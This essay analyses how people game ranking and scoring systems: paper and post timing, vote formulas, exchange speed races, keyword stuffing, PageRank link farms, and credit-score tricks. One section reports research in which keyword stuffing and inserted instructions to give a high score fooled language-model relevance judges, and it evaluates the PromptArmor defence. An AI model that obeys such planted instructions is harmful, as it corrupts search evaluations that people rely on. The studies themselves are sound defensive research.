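The day of submission may also affect how often a paper is cited. Everything submitted between Friday's deadline and Monday's goes into one list, which is longer than the others. Sharma and Desai (2026) studied 37,173 astronomy papers published in six journals in 2020–2023 and found that papers submitted at weekends had lower median citations in every journal. The gap was statistically significant in five, where it ranged from 12% to 26%. Papers may get less attention in a longer list, or different kinds of authors may submit at weekends. Sharma and Desai propose comparing weekend papers with those submitted on Friday afternoon, which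 appear in the same list. If the weekend papers still had fewer citations, the length of the list could not explain the difference.

### Choosing when to post in a feed

An email sent just before the recipient checks their inbox can appear at the top. Timing is harder in a social feed because one post goes to many followers who look at different hours, as Manzoor, Kwak and Kalnis (2016) point out in *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines*. Users of commercial scheduling tools commonly chart when their followers are active and post in the busiest slots. But competitors may choose the same slots, and the posts then push each other down. Manzoor and colleagues found a Twitter schedule that was expected to win more attention with fewer posts than popular methods, partly by avoiding hours with heavy competition.

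It also avoided bunching posts. In data from 2011, readers replied to or retweeted about 0.19% of tweets that stood alone in a feed, but only 0.12% of those in a run of three by the same author.

A more precise method comes from Zarezade, Upadhyay and colleagues (2016), in *RedQueen*. Let *r* be the number of other people's posts above an account's latest post in a follower's feed, so that *r* is 0 at the top. Let *u* be the rate at which the account posts. RedQueen chooses *u* to keep the following cost, added up over time, as low as possible on average:

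½*sr*² + ½*qu*².

Here *s* is how much the follower's attention matters at that hour, and *q* is how costly it is to post. Zarezade and colleagues proved that the best posting rate is

*u* = √(*s*/*q*) × *r*.

The account should post at a rate proportional to the number of posts above its last one. If √(*s*/*q*) is 0.1 per hour, it should post at a rate of one every two hours when five posts are above its last one, and two an hour when twenty are. It should not post when its last post is still at the top, since a new post would only replace its own.

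The posting rule is easy to run. Each time somebody else posts, the program draws a random waiting time. It posts when the first of these waits ends, discards the rest and starts again. It doesn't have to forecast what other accounts will do.

Zarezade and colleagues tested RedQueen on two months of Twitter data from 2009. They replaced the real posting times of 2,000 random users with RedQueen's, keeping each user's number of posts within 10% of the original. On average, a user's latest post was 28% as far down followers' feeds as before and spent 3.5 times as long at the top. Every user's average position improved. RedQueen also did better than the earlier method in *Smart broadcasting* (Karimi and colleagues, 2016), which maximises the time that an account has at least one post among the *k* newest.

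These gains came from changing one account at a time while all the others kept their recorded posting times. Zarezade and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed only one account uses RedQueen, and leave competition between several such accounts to future work.

Exactly one post is at the top of a feed at any moment, so the accounts' shares of time at the top always add up to 100%. An account can get 3.5 times as much time there only by taking it from others. If ten similar accounts all use RedQueen, each will get a tenth of the time at the top, the same as if none of them used it.

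Average position is different, because everyone can gain from taking turns. Suppose two accounts share a feed and post equally often at random times. On average, each has one post above its latest. If both use RedQueen, the account at the top waits until the other has posted, so they alternate strictly and the average falls to one half. With more accounts the turns are less strict, but the account that has sunk furthest is still the most likely to post next.

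However, RedQueen does not hold down the volume of posts. If the other accounts in a busy feed double their output, a RedQueen account with unchanged settings posts roughly 1.4 times as often, because its posts sink faster. Its extra posts then push down the other accounts' posts, and those accounts post more in response. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

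Replacing time order with another rule does not necessarily stop people from timing their posts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2018) describes a program that learned by trial and error when to post, without assuming anything about how the feed was sorted. In a feed that gave some accounts priority, it learned to avoid posting when higher-priority accounts did, and it outperformed RedQueen with the same number of posts.

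### Votes that fade with time

Some sites combine time with readers' votes, so that good posts stay up longer but everything eventually sinks. Reddit, a site where users submit and vote on posts, used such a rule for its "hot" ranking and published it while its code was open source. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

log₁₀(*n*) + *t*/45,000,

where *n* is upvotes minus downvotes and *t* is the time of submission in seconds. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to keep level with one submitted 12.5 hours later.

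The logarithm makes the first votes the most valuable. A new post starts with one vote, from its author. Nine more raise *n* from 1 to 10, which is worth as much as being 12.5 hours newer. The same nine votes on a post that already has 100 are worth only about 28 minutes. Someone with nine friends or nine fake accounts therefore gains the most by having them all vote as soon as the post goes up.

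Hacker News, a technology news site, published a different formula. Leaving aside penalties for certain kinds of post, a story with *v* votes and an age of *t* hours scores

(*v* − 1)^0.8 / (*t* + 2)^1.8.

A story with five votes after one hour ranks the same as one with about 92 votes after ten hours. A few early votes can therefore put a story in front of many more readers, some of whom will also vote for it. So it helps to submit when sympathetic readers are online and there are few other new stories.

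Reddit no longer publishes its ranking formula, but timing still seems to matter. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts of Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for eleven months and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts. A post with twice as many votes in the past ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, while a post twice as old had 39% lower odds. These are correlations, and higher-ranked posts also attract more activity, so the results do not reveal the formula, but they suggest that a concentrated burst of votes would help a post more than the same votes spread over a day.

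### Speed races on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges use price-time priority. They fill the order with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the one that arrived first. They also process messages one at a time, as they come in.

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share in London for £10.00, and a jump in American share prices then makes it worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other traders try to buy at the old price. Even if they all see the news at the same instant and have equally fast computers, one message has to come first. Economists call the profit from winning such a race latency arbitrage.

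Ordinary exchange data show the winners but not the losers, whose orders fail and leave no trace. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore obtained the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including the failed ones. It covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. They found:

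- An average of 537 races a day in each stock of the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, or about one a minute.
- A typical winning margin of 5 to 10 millionths of a second.
- About 22% of all trading volume in these stocks took place in races.
- An average prize of about £2 a race, and a total of about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Six firms won 82% of the races. The investors and firms that post offers bear the cost, because they have to set slightly worse prices to make up for their losses to faster traders. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by 17%.

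The measured size of latency arbitrage depends on what counts as a race. Under the broadest definition, which allows up to three milliseconds between messages, races account for 44% of volume. Even the 22% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim by lobbyists for high-frequency traders that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth. Electronic trading has, however, made markets cheaper to use overall.

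The speed race on exchanges is harder to justify than the race for the top of the arXiv listing, which helped readers find papers that were probably better. Traders in a speed race all react to the same public news, and an investor gains nothing if the price adjusts ten microseconds sooner. Getting faster is also expensive once everyone is fast. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on exchange rooftops to gain an advantage that disappears when a rival buys the same equipment.

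### Batches, random order and rotation

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim) proposes that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and fill them together at a single price. In the London example, the seller would have until the end of the interval to cancel. If it didn't, the traders who wanted the share would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.01 and give most of the gain to the seller.

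Faster traders keep a small advantage at the boundary between batches. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only if news arrives in about the last 10 microseconds of an interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens about one time in 10,000. Speed is worth less when the interval is longer relative to the differences in speed between traders.

Batching alone cannot stop a race, however. arXiv's daily list is already a batch, and authors raced because arXiv ordered the papers within it by submission time. An auction can use price instead, but papers and posts have no price, so a list of them needs another way to break ties.

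Random order is the obvious candidate for a fix. If arXiv shuffled the day's papers, nobody would gain by submitting at 16:00 rather than at noon. In his first paper, Dietrich argued against a shuffle on the grounds that if the top papers had more citations only because they were better, there was nothing to fix, and if visibility was the cause, a shuffle would just move the advantage to other papers. In the second paper he accepted that a separate shuffle for each reader would even out visibility, but objected that readers would still overlook relevant work. That is a fair objection if the aim is to reduce information overload, but a weaker one if the aim is to prevent gaming, because authors cannot race for a place assigned at random.

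Haque and Ginsparg also report the objection that readers may benefit from seeing self-promoted papers first. Shuffling the list would hide which papers their authors had chosen to promote. That loss would have been real in 2004, but it shrinks as more authors learn to time their submissions.

Random order also favors people who submit more. An author with two of the thirty papers in a list is twice as likely to come first as an author with one. This matters little on arXiv, because a second paper takes months to write. A second post on a social network takes seconds, so a shuffled feed would still need to limit how much each person posts. Shuffling orders on an exchange would have the same weakness, because a firm could improve its chances by sending many copies of one order.

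Rotating the list gives similar results without randomness. If a list has thirty papers, the first reader could see it starting from paper 1, the second from paper 2, and so on. Each paper would be at the top for about one reader in thirty. Anyone who knew the starting order and their own number could check the result, whereas a reader cannot tell from a single shuffled list whether the shuffle was fair. A site could instead rotate among authors, giving the top place to whoever has gone longest without it. That would remove the reward for submitting many papers but give people a reason to open several accounts.

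A newest-first feed could use either method within fixed windows. If it shuffled all the posts from each hour, posting at 17:59 would be no better than posting at 17:01, though choosing the right hour would still help. A longer window would further reduce the benefit of timing but make the feed less useful for following events as they happen. A feed could also shuffle everything posted since the reader's last visit. The time of posting would then hardly matter, but readers would have to look through the whole batch to find the latest news.

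arXiv chose to shorten the lists. In January 2009 it divided astrophysics into six sections, although the larger ones still averaged more than ten new papers a day. Both Dietrich and Haque and Ginsparg preferred to order papers by their relevance to each reader. One tool that Dietrich describes, Arxivsorter, asks readers to name a few authors they follow and ranks new papers by how closely their authors are connected to those names through past collaborations. An author could still game this order by recruiting a well-connected co-author, but that is much harder than submitting a paper at one second past four.

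## Keyword stuffing in search, under word-counting rules and learned rankers

A search engine has to pick, from millions of pages, the few that best answer a short typed request, called a query. The simplest way is to count how often the query's words appear on each page. Anyone who can edit a page can raise this count by adding those words. Keyword stuffing means adding query words to a page to raise its rank without making it more useful.

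### From counting words to BM25

Suppose someone searches for "cheap flights Lisbon". The simplest rule gives a page one point each time any of the three words appears on it. A page that repeats "cheap" thirty times then beats a page that uses all three words five times each. The rule also weights all three words equally, although "cheap" appears on far more pages than "Lisbon" and so is weaker evidence of what the searcher wants.

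Search engines correct for this by giving rare words more weight. If a collection has *N* pages and *n* of them contain a word, the weight is often ln(*N*/*n*), the word's inverse document frequency (IDF). In a collection of a million pages, a word found on 100,000 of them has a weight of 2.3, and one found on 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. A single author can barely change these weights, because they depend on everyone else's pages.

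BM25, the standard hand-written formula for matching words, combines IDF with a gentler way of counting. A page's score is the sum, over the words in the query, of

IDF × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bL*/*A*)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *f* is the number of times the word appears on the page.
- *L* is the length of the page in words, and *A* is the average length of a page in the collection.
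- *k*₁ sets how quickly repeated uses of a word lose value. At 0, only the word's presence counts, and at very high values the formula comes close to raw counting.
- *b*, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the formula penalises long pages. At 0, length makes no difference.

Engineers usually set *k*₁ between 1.2 and 2 and *b* at about 0.75. The textbook page *Okapi BM25* (2008) recommends tuning both on a test collection, so people write the formula by hand but often fit its two constants to data.

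On a page of average length, *L*/*A* is 1 and the length terms cancel out. With *k*₁ = 1.2, a query word then earns the following, before the formula multiplies by IDF:

| Times the word appears | Raw counting | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.17 |

However often a page repeats a word, it cannot score more than 2.2 for doing so. Researchers call this levelling-off saturation. The designers of BM25 had honest writers in mind, although saturation looks like a defence against spam. They assumed that a writer chooses a topic and then uses that topic's words more often than other people do. On that assumption, repetition is evidence that the page is about the topic, and even a hundred repetitions cannot show more than that.

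### What saturation leaves open

Saturation makes it pointless to keep repeating one word, but it makes using several query words more attractive. If the three words in the Lisbon query are equally rare, a page that uses one of them 100 times scores 2.17, while one that uses each of them once scores 3. Using every query word once gets a page 45% of the highest possible score, and using each three times gets it 71%.

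A legitimate page about flights might use each query word five times and score 5.3. A spammer can match that score by adding those fifteen words anywhere in any page of the same length, since BM25 ignores grammar and word order. Saturation reduces the weight of later copies of a word, but the first few still count heavily, and each copy takes almost no effort to add.

The length penalty is a second obstacle for spammers. Suppose the average page has 400 words, and a spammer pastes a 40,000-word dictionary onto one page to match every possible query. Each word used once then scores about 0.02, instead of the 1 it would score on a page of average length. But the spammer can split the dictionary over a hundred 400-word pages, where each word scores 1 again. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, an essay on web content manipulation, notes that creating extra content for a search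 engine is nearly always free or extremely cheap.

Very short pages can also exploit length adjustment. A page containing only the three query words earns 1.68 for each, as much as an average page earns by using each word four times. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), by Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, reports a similar problem with another word-matching method, which often returned very short pages containing the query plus a few words. In one example from the paper, a major search engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained only a picture and a three-word insult.

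Researchers had mostly tested their ranking methods on small, controlled collections, such as scientific papers or news stories. Brin and Page note that methods that did well on these collections often did badly on the web, where anyone can publish anything and companies manipulate search engines for profit. A journalist in 1990 had no reason to think about how a search formula would score a story, so tests on old news stories could not show how well the formula would work once authors wrote with their scores in mind.

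### Hidden text and the keywords tag

Stuffing is nearly as old as web search, and by 1996 it had a name, "spamdexing". In 2005 Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, classified the tricks in use at the time with the help of experts at a major search engine company. They distinguish four ways of adding words:

| Technique | What the spammer does | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats a few chosen words | Raises the page for a few queries |
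| Dumping | Adds many unrelated words, even whole dictionaries | Matches many queries, and can rank well for rare words that few pages contain |
| Weaving | Scatters spam words through copied text, such as news articles | Hides repetition from filters |
| Phrase stitching | Joins sentences from different sources | Matches queries on the topic of any of the sentences |

Spammers put keywords wherever search engines looked for them, including titles, web addresses and the clickable text of links. Titles and links were more attractive because search engines usually gave extra weight to the words in them.

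The main drawback of keyword stuffing is that a page full of repeated words puts visitors off, so spammers hid the words from them. They used white text on a white background, or scripts that made text invisible. Some programmed their servers to recognise a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, and to send it a stuffed page while visitors received a normal one. Others let the search engine index a stuffed page that instantly redirected visitors elsewhere.

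The keywords meta tag was a line in a page's code where the author could list the page's topics for search engines. Browsers did not display it, so a camera shop could add the name of every rival brand without customers noticing. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that such metadata had "largely failed" in web search because people abused any text that users did not see. By 2005, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, search engines gave the tag low priority or ignored it. An accurate list of topics would have been useful to search engines, but it looked the same as an inaccurate one and took the same effort to write.

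In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) inspected by hand a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages that MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine, had crawled in August 2004. They classed 13.8% as spam. In a separate sample of .biz pages, about 70% were spam, while a sample of .edu pages, mostly from American universities, contained none. The crawler had already discarded some spam, so the web's true share of spam was probably higher.

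### PageRank and link farms

Brin and Page built Google around a rule that looked beyond a page's own text. PageRank treats a link to a page as a vote for it and gives more weight to votes from important pages. If pages *T*₁ to *T*ₘ link to page *A*, and *C*(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, then

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d*[PR(*T*₁)/*C*(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₘ)/*C*(*T*ₘ)].

The constant *d* is usually 0.85. Each page divides its vote equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page with few outgoing links is worth more. Since every page's value depends on other pages' values, a computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the values barely change. A page's PageRank can be pictured as how often a surfer would arrive there by following a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumping to a random page.

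Like BM25, PageRank is a hand-written rule, but its input is harder for an author to change because useful links have to come from pages that other people control. The weak point is the term 1 − *d*, which gives every page 0.15 regardless of its links. A spammer who owns many pages can use them as a link farm, passing these small amounts to a single target.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a structure that gives the target the highest possible score. Every farm page links only to the target, the target links back to every farm page, and no link leads out of the farm. Let *T* be the target's PageRank, *F* that of each farm page, and *n* the number of farm pages. If no outside page links to the farm,

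*T* = 0.15 + 0.85*nF* and *F* = 0.15 + 0.85*T*/*n*.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*T* = 0.54 + 0.46*n*.

A typical page has a PageRank of about 1, and a page that nobody links to has 0.15. A link farm of 100 pages gives its target a score of about 46, and a farm of 10,000 gives it about 4,600. Doubling a large farm roughly doubles the target's score, because PageRank has no equivalent of BM25's limit on the gain from repeating a word.

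The farm also makes links from outside pages more valuable. When an outside page passes some PageRank to the target, the target sends 85% of it to the farm pages, which send 85% of that back. Over all the round trips, this makes an outside link worth 3.6 times as much to the target as it would be without the farm. Spammers therefore sought links from pages they did not own. They posted links in blog comments and bought expired web addresses that other sites still linked to. Some set up "honey pots", pages with useful material, such as copies of software manuals, that attracted genuine links and contained hidden links to the spam.

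Link farms became common because they became cheap to build. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina say that building one had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier, before the prices of domain names and web hosting fell dramatically. PageRank would therefore have been easier to game in 2005 than in 1998 even if its formula had not changed.

They also report a study of the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. The researchers ranked the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The top group had only 86 sites and the second had 665, yet nearly 20% of the sites sampled from the second group were spam. Almost half of those sampled from the ninth and tenth groups were spam. These figures are rough because they come from samples of at most 50 sites per group, but they show that a high PageRank did not guarantee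 that a site was honest.

Brin and Page had suggested limiting the surfer's random jumps to one page or a chosen group of pages, which they said would make deliberate manipulation "nearly impossible". Farm pages outside that group would then start with 0 instead of 0.15, and a farm of any size would have no PageRank without a link from outside. But the farm would still multiply the value of any outside link by 3.6, so one careless link from a well-ranked page could be enough to make it work. Somebody would also have to choose the trusted pages, and a site that couldn't be reached by links from them would get no PageRank, however good it was.

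### Learned spam filters

Search engines soon supplemented hand-written formulas with filters to detect spam, staff to remove it, and many other signals that they kept secret and changed over time. Google's Panda and Penguin updates, for example, targeted low-quality content and manipulative links. Early search engines were already secretive. Brin and Page quote the chief scientist of one, Lycos, as saying that the services "closely guard the details" of their databases.

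Ntoulas and colleagues show why a learned filter needs more than one signal. Repetitive text shrinks a lot when compressed, and 70% of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam. But many spam pages were not repetitive, and a filter based only on compression caught 28% of the spam.

The researchers therefore combined this measure with many others, such as title length and how often the page's three-word sequences occurred on the rest of the web. They trained a program on the hand-labelled pages to identify which combinations indicated spam. Their best filter caught 86% of the spam pages, and 91% of the pages it flagged were spam. It wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages.

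Spammers could also adapt to a filter like this. A page of words drawn at random from a dictionary contains too few common words, such as "the", so the share of common words helps identify it. Ntoulas and colleagues point out that a spammer could get round this measure by repeating one common word, so they also measured how many different common words a page contained. Copying a news article and adding a few spam words would bring both figures close to normal. The filter's training and test pages came from the same 2004 collection, so its 86% was measured on spam whose authors had never faced the filter.

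### Stuffing against neural rankers

Modern search systems also use neural networks to estimate relevance. These networks learn from examples of queries and the passages that answer them, and can match a query for "inexpensive plane tickets" to a page about cheap flights. Because they can match by meaning, they might be less likely to rank a page higher for containing a few stray query words.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-in-the-Chain*, used keyword stuffing as a baseline for a more elaborate attack. They took pages that a ranker built on the language model BERT had placed between 30th and 60th, and replaced some of the words at a random position in each page with words from the query. All of these pages moved up, by 38 places on average, and 84% reached the top ten. In a second group, which started between 96th and 100th, 89.5% moved up and 24% reached the top ten. Stuffing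 did better against BERT than another attack in the comparison, which carefully replaced words with synonyms.

Some of those pages may have been partly relevant to begin with. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, set a harder test for two kinds of neural ranker by using passages unrelated to the query. Some were real passages on random subjects, and others were words in random order. One kind of ranker, a retriever, turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers and searches the whole collection for the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The other, a reranker, processes the query together with each passage on a shortlist and puts the shortlist in a better order.

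The table shows how often an altered passage ranked first after the researchers inserted the full query at its beginning. BGE and E5 are retrievers that searched more than eight million passages, while MonoT5 is a reranker that ordered a shortlist of only a hundred.

| Model | Real passage, query once | Real passage, query three times | Random words, query once | Random words, query three times |
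|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, smaller | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| BGE, larger | 0.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| E5, before fine-tuning | 6.8% | 14.6% | 20.4% | 47.8% |
| E5, after fine-tuning | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.4% | 22.7% |
| MonoT5, smaller | 7.6% | 29.3% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
| MonoT5, larger | 4.5% | 27.2% | 16.7% | 39.0% |

Including the query once in a passage rarely fooled most of these models, but repeating it worked far more often. The smaller BGE model ranked a nonsense passage above millions of real ones in 2.3% of cases when the passage contained the query once, and in 43.5% when it contained the query three times. Repetition, the oldest form of keyword stuffing, therefore still worked against models that were not designed to count words.

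Nonsense usually did better than real text on another subject. A passage about gardening contains evidence that it doesn't answer a question about tax, while random words give little evidence of any topic except that of the inserted query. Tamber and Lin offer a similar explanation but say the reason is not entirely clear. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool, and nonsense fooled the larger MonoT5 more easily than the smaller one.

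They also trained two classifiers to detect altered passages. Across seven datasets, the better one missed at most 0.5% of passages with inserted keywords and at most 2.2% of those with inserted queries. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of untouched passages in a collection of informal financial posts. Such a filter would probably help a good deal against this particular attack, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same kinds of insertion, much as Ntoulas and colleagues had done twenty years earlier.

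### Language models as relevance judges

Search engineers also use large language models to label whether a passage answers a query. They use these labels to compare search systems and sometimes to train new rankers. If a model labels passages as relevant just because they contain the query words, a ranker trained on those labels may learn the same mistake.

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine language models from four companies on queries and passages from two public search competitions. Human judges had already scored each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each model scored the same passages under three prompts, ranging from a short set of instructions to one that asked for an explanation.

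Most of the stronger models agreed with the human judges about as well as human judges agree with one another. When they disagreed with the judges, they usually called the passage relevant. Human judges rated 33% of the passages as relevant, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rated 53% as relevant under the shortest prompt. The irrelevant passages that GPT-4 accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rejected. This suggests that the words themselves influenced the model, but does not prove it, since passages with more query words may also be harder to judge.

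To find out, the researchers added query words to irrelevant passages. For each of 53 queries, they made a passage of 100 words drawn at random from a large collection of American English texts. They also took real passages that both the human judges and the model had rated irrelevant. They inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words at a separate random position. The correct score was 0 in every case.

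Under the shortest prompt, GPT-4 gave the highest score to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. That is only about 14 passages, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but no passage of random words should be scored as a perfect answer. GPT-4 erred less often when the query words were scattered separately or when either of the longer prompts was used. It erred more often on real but irrelevant passages than on nonsense, but mostly by giving them a score of 1, which is for passages that seem related to the query but do not answer it.

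Alaofi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper OpenAI model, largely resisted keyword stuffing, especially in nonsense passages. Tamber and Lin found the same with a slightly later version, which gave the highest score to at most 0.2% of irrelevant passages with inserted queries or keywords, even when the inserted text appeared three times. So more capable models can learn to ignore stuffing, at least in the form spammers have used since the 1990s.

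Tamber and Lin then did the reverse, adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage instead of adding query words to an irrelevant one. This attack is realistic because a spammer can copy a good answer and insert an advertisement. With one such sentence at the beginning, GPT-4o still rated 53% of the passages as perfectly relevant and gave 98% a score of at least 2. When the relevant passages were about 200 words long and written by GPT-4o itself, it gave every altered version the highest score.

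The 98% overstates the problem, because the instructions defined a score of 2 as an answer that may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fits a good answer with an advertisement in front of it. The 53% is harder to justify, since only passages devoted entirely to the query should have received a 3. Still, a reader would find the right answer in these passages, but not in nonsense with the query pasted into it.

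Multilingual models can respond to keyword stuffing in many languages. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted query phrases in eight languages, including Arabic, Irish, Thai and Vietnamese, into passages from one of the two competitions. They measured how often each of two open-weight models rated a passage too highly. They also inserted instructions to give a high score.

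| Model | No insertion | Query phrase in English | Query phrase in another language | Instruction in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 25–30% or 31%, depending on the language | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 30–36% | 54% |

The query phrases had a modest effect. The exact increases are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives slightly lower starting rates of 19% and 23%. Translated phrases worked about as well as English ones, and for GPT-OSS-20B, Vietnamese was the most effective of the eight languages.

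Vo and colleagues also tried PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model reads each passage first and deletes anything that looks like an attack. It removed inserted instructions well in every language but usually left query phrases alone, because the model did not classify them as attacks. When the researchers told it to look for query phrases, it caught nearly all of them but often missed reworded queries. It also sometimes deleted text from unaltered passages.

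### How BM25 compares

None of these four studies reports in its main results how BM25 would have ranked the altered passages. Alaofi and colleagues used it only to gather passages, while Tamber and Lin, like Liu and colleagues, used it only to draw up shortlists. Liu and colleagues say that neural rankers have proved more sensitive to attacks than earlier models, but all three rankers they attacked were neural. The studies therefore don't directly test whether BM25 or the learned rankers resist these attacks better, but BM25's formula gives a good idea of how it would respond to each one.

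BM25 would probably handle plain keyword stuffing worse than the learned models. Suppose a query has four equally rare words, all passages have average length, and a relevant passage uses three of the four words twice each. This is a realistic match, since the passages that both GPT-4 and the human judges called relevant contained about three quarters of the query's words on average. The relevant passage scores 4.1. A nonsense passage scores 4.0 if it contains the query once and 6.3 if it contains it three times. To score above 6.3, the relevant passage would have to use each of its three words more than 24 times.

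This example slightly overstates BM25's weakness, since the word missing from a relevant passage is often a common word with a low weight, and another passage may contain all four words. But few short passages use every query word more than three times, so a nonsense passage containing three copies of the query would probably rank first for most queries. The neural models in Tamber and Lin's test ranked such passages first in 20% to 48% of cases, and GPT-4o almost never gave them a high score.

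BM25 would do better against the newer tricks. Adding a Vietnamese translation would not raise a page's score, because it shares almost no words with an English query. Adding an English instruction to rate the page highly would not raise the score either, unless it happened to contain a query word, because BM25 cannot follow instructions. The same instruction raised the error rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 22% to 69%.

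An advertisement inserted into a good answer would get past BM25 about as easily as it got past GPT-4o. Adding a 15-word sentence to a typical 58-word passage would lower the score from a query word that appears twice by about 7%, only because the passage is longer. A useful sentence of the same length that didn't repeat the query would lower the score just as much.

Cost also prevents search engines from replacing BM25 with the model that best resists stuffing. In mid-2024, Alaofi and colleagues paid $29.49 for GPT-4 to score about 4,200 passages under the shortest prompt. At that price, scoring eight million passages for a single query would cost about $56,000. Prices have fallen since, but a search engine still cannot afford to run a large model on its whole collection for every query. Instead, it uses a cheap method, such as BM25 or a neural retriever, to choose perhaps a hundred candidates,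 then runs a stronger model on only those. If stuffed pages fill the shortlist, the stronger model can reject them all, but it cannot recover a good page that the cheap method left out.

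## Gaming credit scorecards

Many of the facts in a credit file take years to build up, so some inputs to a credit score are harder to game than those to a search ranking, where a spammer can add a word to a web page in seconds. But most credit scores also use facts that a borrower can change in an afternoon, and some use facts that other people can change for the borrower.

### How a scorecard adds points

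Lenders typically reject applicants whose scorecard points total less than a cut-off, and charge more interest to those just above it. Statisticians usually set the points by logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of an event. If *s* is the total number of points and *α* is a constant, the estimated probability of default is

1 / (1 + e^(*α* + *s*)).

When *α* + *s* is 2, the estimated probability of default is 12%. One more point lowers it to 4.7%, and another to 1.8%. Each point divides the odds of default by about 2.7, whichever fact it came from. Scoring companies then rescale the points to a convenient range, such as 300 to 850 for the American FICO score.

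Adding up points makes a scorecard easy to read, but it also makes the points interchangeable. Thirty points gained through a trick offset thirty points lost through late payments, so a borrower who can't improve one input can work on an easier one instead.

One input that borrowers can easily change is utilisation, the share of a credit limit that they are using. A borrower who owes $1,800 on a card with a $2,000 limit, for example, has a utilisation of 90%. People often run up card balances when they are short of money, so high utilisation lowers American credit scores.

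| What the borrower does | Reported debt | Total limit | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,800 | $2,000 | 90% |
| Pays $1,600 just before the reporting date | $200 | $2,000 | 10% |
| Joins a relative's unused card with an $18,000 limit | $1,800 | $20,000 | 9% |

Card companies usually report balances to credit bureaus once a month. If the borrower pays $1,600 the day before the report and spends it again the day after, the bureau records 10% utilization, although the borrower is in debt for almost the whole month. The payment gives the lender a little information, since someone with no savings would struggle to make it. Joining a relative's card gives no such information, because it requires no money. The borrower still owes $1,800 but ends up with the lowest utilization of the three.

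Averaging utilisation over two years would defeat the first trick. A borrower who used 90% of their credit limit for 23 months and 10% for one month would still average 87%. Averaging would do less against the second trick, because an added card can bring its own past record into the borrower's file.

### Renting someone else's credit history

An authorised user is someone who may use a cardholder's account but isn't liable for the debt. American credit files include these accounts because of a rule against discrimination, the Federal Reserve's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It requires lenders who evaluate credit history to consider accounts on which the applicant is a spouse's authorised user. Without this requirement, someone who had used a husband's or wife's card for twenty years might appear to have no credit history.

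Card companies generally report all authorised users without marking which are spouses. The people who build credit scores therefore cannot tell spouses from other relatives or strangers, and in practice they have to treat them all alike. This created a trade known as piggybacking, in which people pay to join a stranger's old, well-managed account and benefit from its history.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) simulated how much piggybacking would change a person's score. They used a 0-to-100 score built at the Federal Reserve.

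| Score before piggybacking | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| 6 | +10.2 |
| 24 | +4.5 |
| 43 | +12.7 |
| 61 | +10.5 |
| 80 | +4.6 |
| 92 | +0.8 |
| 98 | −1.4 |

People in the middle of the range gained most, and those at the top gained nothing or lost slightly, probably because the new account was no better than the ones they already had. Avery and colleagues found that piggybacking especially helped people with short histories or few accounts. A scorecard has little other evidence about these people, so one good account has a large effect on their scores.

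Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade in rented accounts, but it would also have removed the credit history that spouses gained from each other's accounts. In 2008 the company said that the new version would count authorised-user accounts after all, but would use a secret method to limit the benefit of rented ones.

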